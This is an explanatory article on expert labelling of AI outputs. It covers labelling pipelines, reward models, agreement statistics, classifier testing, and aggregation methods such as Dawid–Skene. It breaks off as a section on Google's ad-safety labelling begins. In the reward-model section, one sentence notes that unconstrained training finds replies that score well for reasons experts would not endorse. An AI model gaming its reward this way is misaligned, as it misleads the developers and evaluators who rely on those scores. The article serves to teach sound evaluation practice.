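# Expert labelling of AI outputs to train and audit models

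## What expert labelling is and how agreement is measured

In expert labelling, specialists judge items, mostly the outputs of AI models, and record their judgments in a form developers can use to train or test a model. The specialists include doctors, lawyers, engineers and reviewers who know a company's content policy. One recorded judgment on one item is a label. Developers pay for labels where no program can check the answer. Software can verify a sum or run code, but judging whether a reply to someone in distress is safe takes a person with clinical training.

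Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they plan to treat an illness without a doctor and asks how much of a drug to take. The chatbot names a dose, and a physician who reads the conversation up to that reply marks the reply unsafe. Two physicians each made 1,200 such judgments for *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of whether language models keep refusing as such conversations go on. Under their written definition, a reply was unsafe if, for example, it recommended a drug, gave a dose or helped the user obtain the medicine.

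The developer can use the physician's mark to train the chatbot itself, adjusting its parameters so that similar replies become less likely. The developer can also combine the mark with many others to train a classifier, a separate model that estimates how likely each reply is to be unsafe, so that the company can block or review risky ones. Or the developer can keep the mark out of training and use it for testing, counting how many of the chatbot's replies physicians call unsafe, or how often the classifier's flags match the physicians' marks. Labels that testers treat as correct are called a reference standard. *TAF-MED* used physicians' labels to check an automated grader, a language model that applies written criteria in place of a human expert, after the grader had judged replies under the same definitions as the physicians.

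Large developers use several of these routes at once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult messages, some analysed the model's responses, and some rated the safety of replies from different models. In a later update, OpenAI listed model training, evaluations and monitoring systems alongside its collaboration with mental-health experts.

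### The labelling pipeline

Expert labelling begins with choosing which items to label. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often a model fails, but it wastes expert time when failures are rare. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a clinician reading 10,000 random messages would expect to find about one. Researchers therefore often oversample the cases they care about. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) sampled between 31 and 47 chatbot replies from each of the ten levels of an automated safety score, so that clearly harmful replies appeared about as often as harmless ones. The share of unsafe replies in such a sample no longer reflects the share in ordinary use. Active learning is a related method that uses the model's uncertainty or errors to choose which items an expert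 labels next. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024), a course outline largely from staff of the labelling company Toloka, presents it mainly as a way to cut labelling costs.

Next, someone writes guidelines that define each label and explain how to handle difficult cases. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a technical report on a model that Thomson Reuters built for legal and other professional work, cite an analysis of evaluation guidelines from major language-processing venues. In that analysis, 77% of the guidelines had at least one of eight recurring faults, including ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and missing instructions for edge cases. Chen and colleagues recommend checking a draft for these faults and then running a calibration round. In this round, a few experts independently label a small, diverse batch with many edge cases, discuss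 where they differed, and amend the guidelines before anyone labels the full set. Chen and colleagues write that skipping this round is the most common cause of low agreement.

Experts also have to qualify. Candidates for *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, took an exam in their own field and then completed a trial task under the same instructions as the real project. A senior specialist reviewed the trial task. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends training labellers, including experts, before and during the work.

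Experts should label independently, because a person who has already seen a verdict tends to drift towards it, which is known as anchoring. The *TAF-MED* physicians did not know which model had written a reply, the automated grader's verdict or the other physician's opinion, and each read the conversations in a different order. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), the clinicians did not know that the study was comparing replies with and without a safety layer. The same clinician rated both transcripts of a matched pair, which the organisers kept apart in the sequence. While the clinicians worked, the research lead answered only questions about procedure and how to apply the rubric. Project managers usually check quality as labelling proceeds. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) describes giving the same items to several people and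 examining where they differ, and reviewing random items from each labeller.

When several people have labelled an item, a majority vote or an average is enough to combine their answers in simple cases, and statistical models of rater error can give more weight to more reliable labellers. The alternative is adjudication, long used in medicine, in which experts who disagree review the case again, by discussion or through a senior reader, until they settle on one label. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology label 94 items drawn from mental-health conversations with chatbots. The two agreed on 41 items. Another 52 were settled by a protocol fixed in advance, under which one rater deferred to the other, and one was kept in the data with both labels. When the researchers repeated their analysis with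 the second rater's labels, no conclusion changed direction, but one error rate moved by 9.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues prefer to send only the disputed items back for discussion and to name a neutral expert beforehand to break deadlocks.

The finished labels are then used for training or testing, and the disagreements are used to revise the guidelines. Lyu and colleagues' trainees raised four questions about the rules while labelling, and the answers led the team to add one trigger to the safety checks and remove one component. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compares less demanding ways for experts to help revise guidelines. They can verify or edit changes that a language model has proposed, answer its clarifying questions, or label examples and give their reasons. After any revision, earlier labels may no longer mean the same thing, so OpenAI warns that its future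 measurements may not be directly comparable with its past ones.

### The forms a judgment takes

A judgment can take several forms, and the cheaper ones generally convey less.

| Form | What the expert records | What it conveys | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | One category, such as safe or unsafe | Which side of a line the item falls on | Little time per item; the line needs careful definition |
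| Severity grade | A point on a scale | How bad the item is | Experts use scales differently |
| Pairwise preference | The better of two outputs | Order only | Reading two outputs for one label |
| Rubric mark | Met or not met, for each criterion on a written list | Which requirements the output failed | Writing the criteria |
| Written correction | An edited version of the output | Where the fault lies and how to mend it | Expert writing time, which grows with the number of faults |
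| Ideal answer | A reply written from scratch | One complete example of good work | The most expert time per item |

Preferences became popular because people find them easy to give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and in some domains people found comparing easier than scoring. Expert comparisons, such as between two legal memoranda, take much longer, but the expert still doesn't have to decide what a score of seven out of ten means.

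Most of the work in rubric-based labelling comes at the start, when the criteria are written. *Xpertbench* has 1,346 tasks with an average of 17 criteria each, or nearly 23,000 criteria in total. Another expert or an automated grader can then apply these criteria to any number of answers. The marks can have more than two levels. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations about adolescent mental health, clinicians first decided whether a criterion applied, then rated whether the chatbot met, partly met or missed it.

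Correcting a draft saves experts time when the draft is mostly right. Chen and colleagues had experts audit criteria that a language model had extracted from reference answers to legal questions, and about 12% of the criteria needed revision. An ideal answer conveys tone and structure as well as content, and developers can train a model to imitate it directly. However, it shows only one good answer and no bad ones.

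### Reward models

A chatbot in training produces far more replies than experts could read. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns to predict the experts' judgments and whose score then trains another model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a reply into a single number, r. The link between that number and the experts' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

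P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives reply A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the gap between two players' ratings.

The training program fits the reward model one pair at a time. When the expert has preferred reply A to reply B, the model scores both, and the program computes the loss −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score. The loss is close to zero when A scores well above B and grows as B's score rises relative to A's. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss and moves to the next pair. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when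 the difference is obvious. They also tried active learning, sending people the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, but this made the result worse on some tasks.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model fitted this way can therefore rank two dangerous replies without indicating that both are dangerous. Developers need class labels or a rubric to capture that. The formula also doesn't distinguish between individual experts. If 70% of clinicians prefer A to B, the best-fitting score for A is about 0.85 points higher, whether every clinician leans slightly towards A or 70% strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B.

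Once fitted, the reward model takes the experts' place. The chatbot writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's behaviour moves away from its starting point:

maximise: average r − β × (distance from the starting model)

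The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strictly training limits it. Without this limit, training tends to find replies that score well for reasons no expert would endorse. Lambert also describes reward models that learn without pairs, either from single answers marked correct or incorrect or from a mark on each step of a chain of reasoning.

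Christiano and colleagues developed the method in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, with non-expert contractors as judges. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI made it widely known by using it to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT.

### Measuring agreement

The usual first check on whether expert labels are meaningful is raw agreement, the share of items to which two experts give the same label. OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two people labelling at random would also agree fairly often, especially when one label is much more common than the other.

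Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement Po and the agreement Pe that chance would produce,

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Suppose two experts read the same 100 outputs, each flags 10 as unsafe, and 5 of their flags coincide. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so raw agreement is 90%. If each had placed 10 flags at random, the probability of both flagging a given output would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the probability of both passing it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is much lower than the raw agreement because most of that agreement was on outputs neither expert flagged.

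Kappa depends heavily on prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to the class. If the experts still disagreed on ten outputs but each flagged 50, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would rise to 0.80. Kappa is also unstable in small samples of rare events. If the experts in the first example had shared six flags instead of five, kappa would have been 0.56. Data from Lyu and colleagues' trainees show the effect. The trainees agreed on whether a conversation called for a crisis resource in 80 of 94 items, or 85%, with a kappa of 0.59. On the rule about medication, they agreed on 93 of 94 items with a kappa of 0.88, which the researchers marked as fragile because it rested on five positive items.

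Grades need a variant of kappa called weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A disagreement between "moderate" and "high" counts less than one between "none" and "high". The same two trainees gave identical severity grades to only 59 of 94 items (kappa 0.51), but their grades were within one level of each other on 89, and weighted kappa was 0.68.

Krippendorff's alpha approaches the problem from the side of disagreement:

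alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with ordered scales and with missing labels, so it suits projects where not every expert labels every item. For the two experts with ten flags each, the observed disagreement is 0.10 and the expected disagreement, calculated by pooling all 200 labels, is 0.181, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or 0.45. For two raters and simple categories, alpha and Cohen's kappa are usually close but not identical, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, calls them mathematically equivalent. In *SAFE-Teen*, three clinicians judged each of 658 pairings of a conversation with a criterion, and their alpha was 0.55. The study attributes the disagreement to real differences in clinical judgment about when a criterion applies.

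A chance-corrected statistic depends on how chance agreement is defined. James describes an alternative to kappa, Gwet's AC1, that is steadier when one class is rare. For the same labels on the same 100 outputs, AC1 is 0.88, twice the kappa. Researchers often describe ranges of kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted. Readers can judge the agreement for themselves if a report gives the raw agreement, a corrected statistic with its confidence interval, and the prevalence.

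### Testing a classifier against labels

Once a reference standard exists, testers can score a classifier or an automated grader against it. *TherapyGym* (2026), a framework for evaluating and training therapy chatbots, compared its automated safety judge with human experts on 97 items. Both checked for mishandled risk of harm to self or others. The experts found 26 violations. The judge flagged 21 of them and wrongly flagged 31 of the other 71 items.

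| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of true violations that the classifier flags | 21/26 = 0.81 |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable items that it leaves alone | 40/71 = 0.56 |
| Precision | Share of its flags that are right | 21/52 = 0.40 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.54 |
| Area under the curve | Chance that a random violation scores higher than a random acceptable item | Requires scores, not yes-or-no flags |

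Plain accuracy, the share of items a judge gets right, is misleading when violations are rare. In the same data, the experts found two replies that mishandled abuse. The judge caught both but raised five false alarms, so its accuracy was 95%, lower than the 98% that a judge that never flagged anything would have scored.

Precision also falls as violations become rarer, even if the classifier stays the same. Violations made up 27% of the self-harm items above. If they made up 1%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 2%, and reviewers would have to check about fifty flags for each real violation. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. *TherapyGym* deliberately accepts false alarms from its judge, on the ground that a missed violation harms a patient far more than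 an unnecessary flag does.

### What makes a labeller an expert

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-processing papers report their labellers, counts only people with specialised knowledge relevant to the task as experts, such as medical professionals, lawyers and trained linguists. It puts students in a related field in a middle category. In practice, the boundary is unclear. Lyu and colleagues call their two doctoral trainees "the clinicians", while *Xpertbench* required at least three years of professional experience. Chen and colleagues stress how narrow the relevant knowledge can be. An experienced cardiologist may have no working proficiency in oncology, and a tax specialist may be little help with securities.

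Knowing a field and applying a guideline consistently are different skills. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence. The three authors, doctoral students in political science, used written codebooks to classify texts from 14 published studies. On one task, their agreement (alpha) was about 0.27. After they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases and labelled the same 100 texts again, it rose to 0.64, though their knowledge of politics had hardly changed. Some of the gain may have come from their having written the new rules and seen the texts before. But most of the recent language models they tested also agreed more closely with them under the new codebook, without those advantages.

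Using specialists did not resolve the disagreements either. Nakamura and colleagues asked scholars with relevant expertise to label texts from two of the studies, and found no systematic sign that they differed from the students more than the students differed among themselves. The texts were political and the questions were yes-or-no, so the result may not apply to labelling a dose recommendation, where a layperson may not know that the dose is dangerous.

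Experts can agree closely and still be wrong. James says that an oversimplified or biased guideline can produce high agreement, as can a tight deadline that pushes everyone towards the same superficial reading. Experts with similar training may also agree because they share a bias, so James asks researchers to document who their labellers were, how they recruited them and what training they gave them.

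## Theory and simulation of imperfect labels

Even careful experts mislabel some items. Given assumptions about how these mistakes arise, researchers can predict mathematically how they affect combined labels, models trained on the labels and test scores. The most important assumption is that experts err independently of one another.

### Combining several experts

Three experts each label a reply safe or unsafe, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. For any individual accuracy p, the majority's accuracy is 3p² − 2p³. With five such experts it would be 94.2%, and with nine, 98.0%. Condorcet published the general result in 1785. *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,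 explains that if voters are independent and equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

The reliability of a majority label also depends on the margin of the vote. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d). A unanimous verdict from the three experts is right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one verdict is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than asking one expert. The experts would split two to one on 48% of items, so much of the benefit of three votes is that they show which labels need another look.

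The gain from majority voting shrinks when experts make the same mistakes. *Jury Theorems* warns that secret voting does not make votes statistically independent, because common causes still link them. Experts who never speak to each other may have trained in the same schools, and they read the same guideline and the same incomplete transcript. Suppose an ambiguous guideline leads all three experts to the wrong label on 10% of items. If each expert is still right on 80% of all items, each must be right on 88.9% of the rest. The majority is then right on 96.6% of the rest, or 86.9% of all items, and the gain over a single expert falls from 9.6 percentage points to 6.9. Adding experts would raise the majority's accuracy towards 90% but never above it.

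*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves a general version of this limit. However many jurors vote, the accuracy of their majority verdict at best approaches the probability that their shared evidence is not misleading. In one of the paper's examples, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene and the whole jury concludes that the person is guilty. A chatbot transcript that leaves out the user's kidney disease could mislead a panel of physicians in the same way. On items where each expert is more likely to be wrong than right, extra votes make the majority less accurate. If each expert is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine 27%.

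Statisticians often summarise shared error as a correlation between raters' mistakes, where 0 means the mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, proves for one standard model of correlated voters that the accuracy of three falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. In that model, a correlation of 0.4 would reduce the three experts' 89.6% to about 82.5%. A related formula converts k correlated votes into an effective number of independent ones:

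effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models judging how one sentence relates to another. The reference standard was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates were predicted to reach 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

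People did better in the same study, with ten human labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Kohli drew those labels from pooled results as though the annotators were interchangeable, and the task needed no professional training, so the figure may not carry over to specialists. A panel with varied backgrounds should still be worth more than its size suggests. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes Ladha's 1992 result that groups whose errors tend to offset each other can raise the majority's accuracy, even if some voters are poorly informed.

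### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight and ignores the kinds of mistake each one makes. A physician who misses half of all unsafe replies but almost never flags a safe one should carry more weight when flagging a reply than when passing it. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each expert's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They intended the method for patient records. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes software for fitting their model, applies it to anaesthetists rating patients' health and to dentists assessing teeth.

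The model assumes that every item has one true class, hidden from everyone. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each label for each true class. With two classes the table reduces to the share of unsafe replies that the rater flags and the share of safe replies that the rater flags by mistake. If the tables are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each true class:

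P(class c, given the labels) ∝ P(c) × the product, over raters, of P(that rater's label, given c)

In practice nobody knows the tables or the classes, so the algorithm estimates them in turn, a procedure Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". It starts with a guess at the classes, usually the majority vote, and estimates each rater's table from it. It then uses the tables to compute new class probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

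Consider an invented set of 100 replies, each labelled by physicians A, B and C.

| Who flagged the reply as unsafe | Replies | Majority label | Final probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | Unsafe | Over 99% |
| A and one other | 18 | Unsafe | 98% |
| A alone | 12 | Safe | 72% |
| B and C, but not A | 1 | Unsafe | 80% |
| B alone or C alone (four each) | 8 | Safe | 19% |
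| Nobody | 52 | Safe | 1% |

The majority vote marks 28 replies unsafe. A flagged 27 of those 28, but also 12 of the other 72, so at first A looks careless. B and C each flagged 19 of the 28 and 4 of the 72. With these rates, Bayes' rule gives a reply flagged by A alone a 21% chance of being unsafe. The algorithm therefore counts each of those 12 replies as 0.21 of an unsafe reply and 0.79 of a safe one, and re-estimates the tables. The probability rises to 29% in the second round, 34% in the third, and eventually settles at 72%. In the final tables, A catches 92% of unsafe replies, B and C catch about half, and all three wrongly flag about 6% of safe ones. The estimated number of unsafe replies is 38, compared with 28 under the majority vote.

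The overlaps explain the reversal. Of the 23 replies B flagged, A also flagged 18 and C only 10. Under the model, this is better explained by A catching violations the other two miss than by A flagging too readily. If A flagged too readily, A's flags would not coincide with B's and C's so often.

No calculation on these labels can reveal an error that all three physicians share. Suppose ten of the 52 replies that nobody flagged recommended a dangerous combination of drugs, and none of the three knew about the interaction. The table would be the same, so the algorithm would still estimate that A catches 92% of unsafe replies, although the true figure would be about 73%. Finding those ten replies would take outside information, such as a pharmacologist's review.

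The labels alone also don't determine which of the model's two hidden classes is "unsafe". *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that swapping the two classes, along with the raters' error rates, fits the labels equally well. Users have to assume that at least one rater is better than chance.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that when the Dawid–Skene model's assumptions hold, its error shrinks as fast as any method's can. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three labels per item and raters who erred more on one class than the other, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. Giving each rater a single reliability weight did not help, because a single weight cannot represent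 a different error rate for each class.

Shared errors can make the Dawid–Skene model less accurate than a simple majority vote, because it treats agreement between raters as independent confirmation. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three automated raters, two of which share training data. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong class even when it is given each rater's true error rates. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0%, though on another dataset it scored 89.5% against 88.7%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate a ceiling on how often two models would agree on a false claim, but some pairs exceeded that ceiling when checked against true labels.

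### Which errors a classifier averages out

A classifier trained on many labels can recover from some kinds of label noise, depending on what the errors are related to. With random noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. With class-dependent noise, that chance depends on the true class, as when experts miss unsafe replies more often than they wrongly flag safe ones. With item-dependent noise, it depends on the content, as when experts misjudge replies about one unfamiliar drug.

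For random and class-dependent noise, one equation describes what the classifier sees. Let s be the share of unsafe replies that experts flag and f the share of safe replies that they flag:

P(flagged) = f + (s − f) × P(truly unsafe)

Both probabilities refer to replies with the same features. If experts are wrong at random 20% of the time, the chance of flagging an unsafe reply, s, is 0.8 and the chance of flagging a safe one, f, is 0.2. A kind of reply that is unsafe 60% of the time then gets a flag 56% of the time, and one that is unsafe 40% of the time gets a flag 44% of the time. Both flag rates are on the same side of 50% as the true rates, so with enough data a sufficiently flexible classifier learns the same boundary as it would from perfect labels. However, the noise shrinks differences in the flag rate to 0.6 times their true size, so detecting them takes roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8,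 times as many labels.

Random label errors have a similar effect on reward models. If 90% of ideal judges would prefer reply A to reply B, the Bradley–Terry score gap should be 2.2 points. Random errors in 20% of the comparisons reduce the observed preference to 74% and the fitted gap to about 1.05. A still scores higher than B, but the smaller gap gives a weaker training signal about how much better A is.

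Class-dependent noise shifts the decision boundary. If experts catch 60% of unsafe replies and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, the probability that a reply is flagged is 0.05 + 0.55 × P(truly unsafe). This exceeds one half only when the reply is at least 82% likely to be unsafe. A classifier trained on such labels becomes as lenient as the experts, and more of their labels will not change that. But it still ranks replies in the right order, because a higher true risk always produces a higher flag rate. A developer who knows the two error rates can therefore correct the leniency by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.325. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* shows that this kind of correction works even if raters' errors are not independent, as long as their error rates are known and they flag the two classes at different rates.

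Item-dependent noise is harder to correct because s and f vary between kinds of reply, so a single correction for the whole dataset fails here too. Suppose experts label 70% of the unsafe replies about one herbal remedy as safe. The classifier will learn that replies about this remedy are mostly safe, and more data will make it more confident. No one can tell from the labels whether the remedy is usually harmless or the experts usually overlook its dangers.

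| Noise | What a classifier learns from unlimited data | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The correct dividing line | More labels |
| Class-dependent | The correct ranking, with the line in the wrong place | Measuring the two error rates and moving the threshold |
| Item-dependent | The experts' mistake, as if it were true | Better labels for the affected items |

These results describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Real models train on finite datasets and can memorise individual wrong labels, so experiments are needed to measure how much random noise hurts them.

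### Testing against a flawed reference standard

Errors in a reference standard distort the measured quality of a classifier. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time and the reference labels are right 90% of the time, with two classes and independent errors. Both are right on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of items and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. They agree in both cases, so the classifier appears to be 86% accurate. A perfect classifier would appear to be 90% accurate against the same labels.

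With independent errors and known label accuracy r, a tester can undo the distortion:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

Here the corrected accuracy is (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95. Taking the majority vote of three independent experts, each right 90% of the time, also helps. The labels are then right 97.2% of the time, and the same classifier appears 92.5% accurate.

Label errors distort measured sensitivity much more when the class is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe and the experts mislabel 10% of each class. They mark 45 of the unsafe replies as unsafe, along with 95 of the 950 safe ones. A perfect classifier flags only 45 of these 140 replies, so its measured sensitivity is 32%, even though it catches every unsafe reply. A tester who gets such a result should have someone recheck the expert labels before attributing the errors to the classifier.

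Shared errors have the opposite effect. A classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy when it repeats more than half of the reference standard's mistakes. For example, a test has 100 items, ten of them mislabelled, and a classifier repeats eight of those ten mistakes and makes two of its own. It is right on 90 items but disagrees with the labels on only four, so its measured accuracy is 96%. The better classifier with independent errors would score 86% on the same test, so a developer choosing by score would pick the wrong one.

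Shared errors can bring the 95% classifier's score back up to 95% at most, because the classifier makes only half as many mistakes as the labels contain. The danger is greatest when the same experts, or others with the same training, label both the training data and the test data. The classifier then learns their item-dependent mistakes, and the test counts those mistakes as correct.

Evaluation with automated graders still requires sound labels. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues about using a smaller set of true labels to correct a grader's bias. When the grader is no more capable than the model under test, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

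### More items or more raters

A fixed budget can buy one label each on many items or many labels each on a few. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, simulated both options. Korn and Welty summarised it for Google Research in *Building better AI benchmarks* (March 2026). They concluded that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough if the tester divides them well between items and raters.

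The simulator draws on four collections of human judgments:

- Toxicity contains 107,620 social media comments labelled by 17,280 people.
- DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety.
- D3code contains 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness.
- Jobs contains 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters per tweet. The researchers used two of its questions, one with five possible answers and one with twelve.

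For each collection, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to the variation in people's answers. They then simulated human labels and the outputs of two models. Model A followed the same distribution as the people, and model B followed a slightly distorted version, so a good test should rate A higher. The researchers varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and recorded which combinations allowed the test to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

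The best split depended mostly on the measure used to compare the models. Accuracy reduces the human labels on each item to the most common one and counts how often a model matches it, so it treats a comment that 55% of people call toxic the same as one that 95% call toxic. Total variation compares the full spread of answers, so it captures that difference. For each measure, the table gives the smallest tested budget that was enough to detect the difference between the models, and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget. These figures are for the second-largest distortion tested.

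| Data | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, five answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, twelve answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The advice to use more than ten raters therefore applies mainly when a tester wants to know how opinions are distributed. For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five sets. Similarly, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), an earlier simulation study, found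 that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

The 1,000-label figure means only that every dataset had at least one measure that detected the difference with that many labels or fewer. Accuracy on Toxicity and D3code needed 2,500. Smaller differences between models would take more labels to detect. Some of the winning combinations would also make poor safety tests. A thousand labels at 120 per item cover about eight comments, which could not represent the ways a chatbot fails. So few items can suffice in the simulation because it generates them all from one fitted distribution.

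Telling which of two models is better is also easier than measuring how good either one is. Independent label errors lower both models' scores, often without changing their order, so one label per item can be enough to compare them. A company that wants to state that its classifier misses 5% of crisis messages needs labels accurate enough to support that number, and several experts per item may be worth the cost.

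Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore different kinds of label noise or check their recommendations by collecting new data. Their simulator also treated the answers on each item as independent of the answers on other items, but a strict rater affects every item they label. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by resampling real raters along with their habits. On the Toxicity dataset, the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation kept batches of comments together with the people who had rated them.

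This matters more for expert labelling than for crowdsourcing, because a few specialists often label everything. In *TAF-MED*, for example, having the two physicians label more replies would not have shown whether a third would use a different threshold.

### Assumptions that real labelling breaks

Most of these calculations assume that each item has one correct label. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, distinguish mistakes from plausible differences in judgment, both of which appear in the data as disagreement. If two psychiatrists disagree about whether a reply was too blunt, both may have good reasons. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) argues that Dawid–Skene is unsuitable here because it treats the minority view as error and discards information that a model could learn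 from. A developer can instead train the model to predict the share of experts who would choose each label. But that approach preserves mistakes along with legitimate differences, so it suits questions of tone better than questions with a correct answer, such as dosage.

Cases also differ in difficulty, but Dawid–Skene assumes that a rater is equally good on every case of the same class. It therefore gives an obvious overdose and an obscure drug interaction the same chance of being missed. Difficult cases also lead several experts to make errors at once, which breaks the independence assumption. Active learning can make this worse by selecting the cases a model is most uncertain about. Gruber and colleagues point out that it usually assumes an error-free labeller and equally difficult cases, yet the selected cases may also be the hardest for experts.

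As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes, Dawid–Skene assumes that each rater behaves the same way throughout. But experts get tired, learn from earlier cases and receive revised guidelines partway through a project. A single table of error rates averages over these changes, so a physician who was lenient in the first week and strict in the second appears moderately accurate in both. Repeating a few items at intervals can expose this drift if the physician does not recognise them.

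## Training experiments with language models and text classifiers

In a training experiment, researchers change who supplies the labels or which items are labelled, train a model on each set of labels, and compare the results. Few of these experiments use specialists. A well-known exception comes from Google's advertising business. A later study of hate speech used crowd workers, but it more carefully separated the effects of who labelled the items, which items were labelled, and how many.

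### Google's ad-safety experiment

Advertising policies change and new kinds of bad ad appear, so a company may have to retrain its classifiers often, and a small training set makes that much easier. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a loop that Google Ads uses to choose which ads experts should label. With clickbait as the example, it works as follows:

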